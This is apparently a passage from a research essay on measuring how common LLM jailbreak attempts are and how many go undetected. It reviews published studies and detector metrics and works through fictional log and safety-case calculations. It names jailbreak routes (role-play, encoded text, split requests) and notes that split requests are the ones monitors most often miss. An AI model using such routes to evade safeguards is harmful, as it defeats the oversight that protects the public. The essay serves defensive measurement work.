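Two studies come closer to measuring how common jailbreaking is, but neither measures what a defender needs. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined six public datasets containing 2,224,629 conversations. It labelled 73,941 of them as failed jailbreaks and 36,288 as successful ones. By these labels, 5.0% of the conversations were jailbreak attempts, and about a third of the attempts succeeded.

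The labels come from software that scores how toxic a text is, not from a judgement of what the user wanted. A conversation counted as a jailbreak attempt if the user's text scored above 0.5, and as a successful one if the model's reply did too. Insulting the chatbot could therefore count as an attempt, while a polite request for help with a poison might not, even if the model gave full instructions.

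Zeng and colleagues' pattern list flagged jailbreaks in at most 0.8% of their conversations, less than a sixth of Creo and colleagues' rate. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies define a jailbreak.

Creo and colleagues also compared the complexity of jailbreaks with that of other conversations and found almost no difference. They concluded that ordinary users' jailbreaks have limited sophistication, which fits Talos's observation that simple tricks often work. However, their method would have classified a sophisticated jailbreak with no toxic language as a normal conversation, so it could miss the attempts most likely to contradict their conclusion.

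In the other study, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed people directly. They screened 3,270 adults in the United Kingdom in June and July 2024 and analysed answers from 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. Of these, 114 said they had once tried to get an answer that the chatbot had refused to give, and 117 said they had tried several times. Together they are 25% of the 906, with a 95% interval of about 23% to 28%. Among the 834 people with a recorded answer about refusals, the rate is 28%.

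This estimate is a valuable comparison because it doesn't depend on any detector, but it relies on respondents' honesty and memory, although the survey was anonymous. It also leaves out anyone who used a trick from the start and never met a refusal, because the survey asked people about overcoming a refusal only if they had reported one.

Many of the 231 people probably did nothing a safety team would worry about. Their reasons were, about equally often, entertainment, curiosity about the chatbot's limits and a wish for particular information. One said the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent request. Rephrasing such a request does not count as an attempt here, because the rules never forbade the request.

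The survey gives the share of people who have ever tried, so estimating a monthly count requires more assumptions. Suppose a service has one million weekly users who hold 10 million conversations a month. If 25% of them tried twice on average over the past year, they made 500,000 attempts, or about 42,000 a month. That is 0.4% of conversations. If they tried ten times each, the share would be 2.1%. Grosse and Ebert recorded only "once" or "several times", so we can't tell from their data which estimate is closer to the true share.

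### What companies publish about their detectors

Dividing confirmed detections by the detection probability gives an estimate of attempts, but the probabilities that companies publish are not suitable for this. OpenAI tested the misuse monitor for GPT-6 Astra on a mixture of difficult cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples. The score could be lower than the detection rate on real attempts because the test includes many borderline cases, or higher because investigators can contribute only the attacks they know about.

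The testing organisation SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones. The 82.9% is not the detection probability for a log of flags, because a model can refuse a request without any detector flagging it. *ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards* reports OpenAI's figure of 84% for an earlier product's monitor, also on a chosen test set.

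OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives F1 scores for models that judge whether text breaks a policy. The larger of the two published models scored 82.9% on a moderation test. F1 combines precision and recall, so that score is consistent with any recall from about 71% to 100%, depending on the precision. A defender would need the recall alone, measured on attacks similar to those the service receives.

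We can't tell how many attacks a system misses from its flag rate on real traffic alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) cites an earlier safety system that refused 0.38% of production traffic, and reports that a newer system flagged 0.05% in a trial on live traffic. In 10 million conversations, those rates would produce 38,000 refusals and 5,000 flags. The newer system resisted human testers well and may have far fewer false alarms, but neither rate includes the attempts that the system missed.

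Companies also choose thresholds for reasons unrelated to counting attacks. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic set its cyber classifiers with a wide safety margin and accepted that they would block some harmless requests. A wider margin can raise the number of flags even if attackers behave the same way.

There appears to be no published estimate of how many attempts go undetected on any major AI service. Companies may have internal estimates, but outsiders have nothing comparable to Dyck and colleagues' estimate for corporate fraud.

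### A fictional month of 10 million conversations

A company with access to its own logs can make better estimates. In one fictional month, a company stores all 10 million of its conversations, and each attempt takes up one conversation. Reviewers have removed the false alarms, and the company has used seeded attempts to estimate the detection probability for each of the three routes from the earlier examples.

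| Route | Confirmed detections | Detection probability | Estimated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 600 | 60% | 1,000 |
| Encoded text | 300 | 20% | 1,500 |
| Request split over several messages | 100 | 4% | 2,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 5,000 |

Attackers made about 5,000 attempts, or one in every 2,000 conversations, and the company missed about 4,000 of them.

The estimated total depends heavily on the 4% detection rate for split requests. If the company seeded 200 split requests and detected eight, the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 8%. The 100 detections would then represent 5,000 attempts at 2% and 1,250 at 8%, so the total would be between 3,750 and 7,500. At 8%, encoded text would replace split requests as the most common route.

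By comparison, chance variation in the 1,000 detections adds a standard error of only about 270 attempts. An error in the detection probability for role-play also matters much less. The total would be 5,200 if that probability were 50% instead of 60%, and about 4,860 if it were 70%. The company should therefore spend most of its testing budget on split requests, even though they produce the fewest detections.

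None of these calculations includes a fourth route that the company has never detected. For that, it can compare the total with a random audit. If there were 5,000 attempts, an audit of 30,000 conversations should find

30,000 × 5,000 / 10,000,000 = 15 attempts

provided that reviewers can recognise them. Because of chance, the audit would usually find between 8 and 23. It should find about 11 if the true total is 3,750 and about 22 if it is 7,500, so it is too small to narrow the range much.

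If the audit does find 15, that result alone gives a 95% interval of about 2,800 to 8,200 attempts. The agreement between the two methods is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that 5,000 is right. A result of 40 would be more informative, because it would imply at least 9,500 attempts. The company would then have good reason to suspect that attackers had found a new route or that its estimate of the detection probability was much too high. Reading those 40 conversations should show which explanation is correct.

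Finding fewer attempts than expected is harder to interpret. If reviewers recognise every role-play and encoded attempt but only a fifth of the split requests, they will find about nine attempts on average. Nine is within the normal range when 15 are expected, so the company might not notice that its reviewers were missing most split requests. It could test the reviewers by mixing seeded split requests into the material they review.

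### Rescanning old logs with a newer detector

Unlike rangers, a company that stores conversations can also run a better detector on last year's log to look for attempts that the old one missed. The attackers have already acted, so they can't respond to the new detector. Any difference between the two detectors' results on the same log therefore comes from the detectors themselves.

Suppose a newer detector scans the fictional month and finds 400 confirmed split requests, including 16 of the 100 that the old detector found. The company now knows of

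100 + 400 − 16 = 484

different split requests. The old detector therefore found at most 100/484, or 21%, of them. This limit requires no assumption about independence, only that reviewers have confirmed the cases.

Estimating the total does require independence. The capture–recapture formula gives 100 × 400 / 16 = 2,500 split requests, which is consistent with the seeded tests. The interval is wide, roughly 1,500 to 4,400, because the overlap is only 16.

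The result would be misleading if the company had trained the new detector on the old detector's finds. The new detector might then recognise 60 of the old 100, and the formula would give only 667 split requests. To avoid this, the company should keep a random share of the old finds out of training and use only that share to measure the overlap. The two detectors may still share blind spots, which would make the estimate too low.

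Rescanning can also help compare months, because one detector can scan them all. But a detector trained on June's attacks will probably recognise them better than January's, which could look like a rise in attempts. Seeded attempts that reflect each month's methods would help correct for this difference in detection.

Some detectors need more than stored text. OpenAI's safeguards include classifiers that use patterns in a model's internal activity while it writes, and the company has to train them separately for each model. To use one on an old log, the company would have to run the conversations through the model again. If the company isn't allowed to keep the text, it can run a new detector alongside the old one as requests arrive and save only the counts. This can't detect attempts made before the new detector existed.

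### Turning attackers' effort into a risk estimate

The number of attempts is a poor measure of harm if most people give up after a few minutes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that accounts for how long people persist. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated limit. The one in the paper concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm.

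Clymer and colleagues use "attempt" to mean more than two weeks of work towards such harm by one novice with less than $30,000. Below, "project" means an attempt in this sense, to avoid confusion with a single forbidden request.

The developer first hires a red team, people who try to get past the safeguards without doing real harm. They work through a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each person takes to get useful answers. Bans would interrupt this work, so the developer doesn't enforce them. Instead, it adds the time it would take to get a new account, which a separate team measures.

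The method then needs two curves. One gives the chance *p*(*t*) that a project succeeds after *t* weeks of work, and the other describes how long people are willing to continue. With *f*(*t*) as the distribution of that time, *a* as the number of projects a year and *D* as the expected damage from a success, the yearly risk is

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer calculates this once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds. The paper's formula for the world without the assistant uses the success curve for an assistant without safeguards. This appears to be a mistake, because the paper defines a separate curve for having no assistant.

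Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. Suppose a novice with an unsafeguarded assistant makes *Q* requests a week, and getting past the safeguards for *r* requests takes *E*(*r*) extra weeks. Then

*p* with safeguards, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) weeks = *p* without safeguards, after *r*/*Q* weeks

If *Q* is 10 and each request takes an extra fifth of a week, ten requests take three weeks instead of one, so all progress takes three times as long. The table applies this slowdown to 40 fictional projects a year.

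| Time people will spend | Share of projects | Success, no assistant | Success, no safeguards | Success, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 70% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 25% | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 36 weeks | 5% | 3% | 20% | 5% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.11 | 1.18 | 0.20 |

Someone who works for 12 weeks with a safeguarded assistant gets only as far as they would in four weeks with an unsafeguarded one, so the success rate falls from 5% to 1%. The assistant adds 1.07 expected successes a year without safeguards and 0.09 with them. Multiplying each by *D* gives the added damage.

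The few people who persist for 36 weeks cause half of the remaining successes. If they made up 10% of projects instead of 5%, and fewer people stopped at four weeks, the added risk would rise from 0.09 to 0.13 successes a year. An accurate estimate of the average attacker's patience would therefore not be enough to estimate the added risk.

### Which inputs the logs could supply

Logs could help estimate the number of projects, *a*, but only if analysts can link conversations into projects. The 5,000 attempts in the fictional month might come from thousands of people who each tried once and had no project. Projects that use other models or no AI also count towards *a*, but they do not appear in the company's log.

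Logs also contain evidence of how long people persist, but a ban ends an account's record early. Suppose a company detects 100 accounts and bans 50 at the end of the first week. Of the other 50, 30 stop during the second week and 20 continue, so 40% of the accounts that were free to continue persisted beyond two weeks. Dividing 20 by all 100 accounts would give 20%, but that counts every banned user as someone who gave up. Even 40% may be too low, because companies tend to ban the users who try most often. Banned users may also carry on with new accounts or other models.

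When analysts have linked accounts to known attackers, the company can use the log to count each attacker's weekly requests and measure how long the attacker took to get a useful answer after a refusal. It can then compare these times with the red team's. One assumption in the safety case is that the red team is more skilled than novice attackers on average. If many real novices are faster than the red team, that assumption is probably wrong. Finding no faster attackers is weaker evidence that it is right, because the fastest attackers may also be the hardest to detect.

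Logs don't show how likely a project is to succeed or how much damage it would do, so the developer has to estimate these from tests of the model's abilities and experts' judgement. The curve for a world without the assistant should also account for rival models. Otherwise the developer would attribute to the assistant harm that an attacker could have caused just as easily with an uncensored model.

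The model makes further simplifications, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. For example, it treats the number of projects as fixed, although safeguards might discourage some people from starting one and a capable assistant might attract others. The developer can choose pessimistic values, but doing so for every input may make the estimated risk too high to be useful.

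Clymer and colleagues also simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a simple trick that removes the safeguards for any request. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit. They suggest the developer should respond within one month, which is possible only if it learns about the jailbreak in time. If 20 projects were using the jailbreak and the developer had an independent 4% chance of detecting each, it would have a 44% chance of detecting none. The safety case therefore relies on the red team to keep looking for new jailbreaks after release, including on social media and black markets, instead of waiting for attackers to appear in the log.
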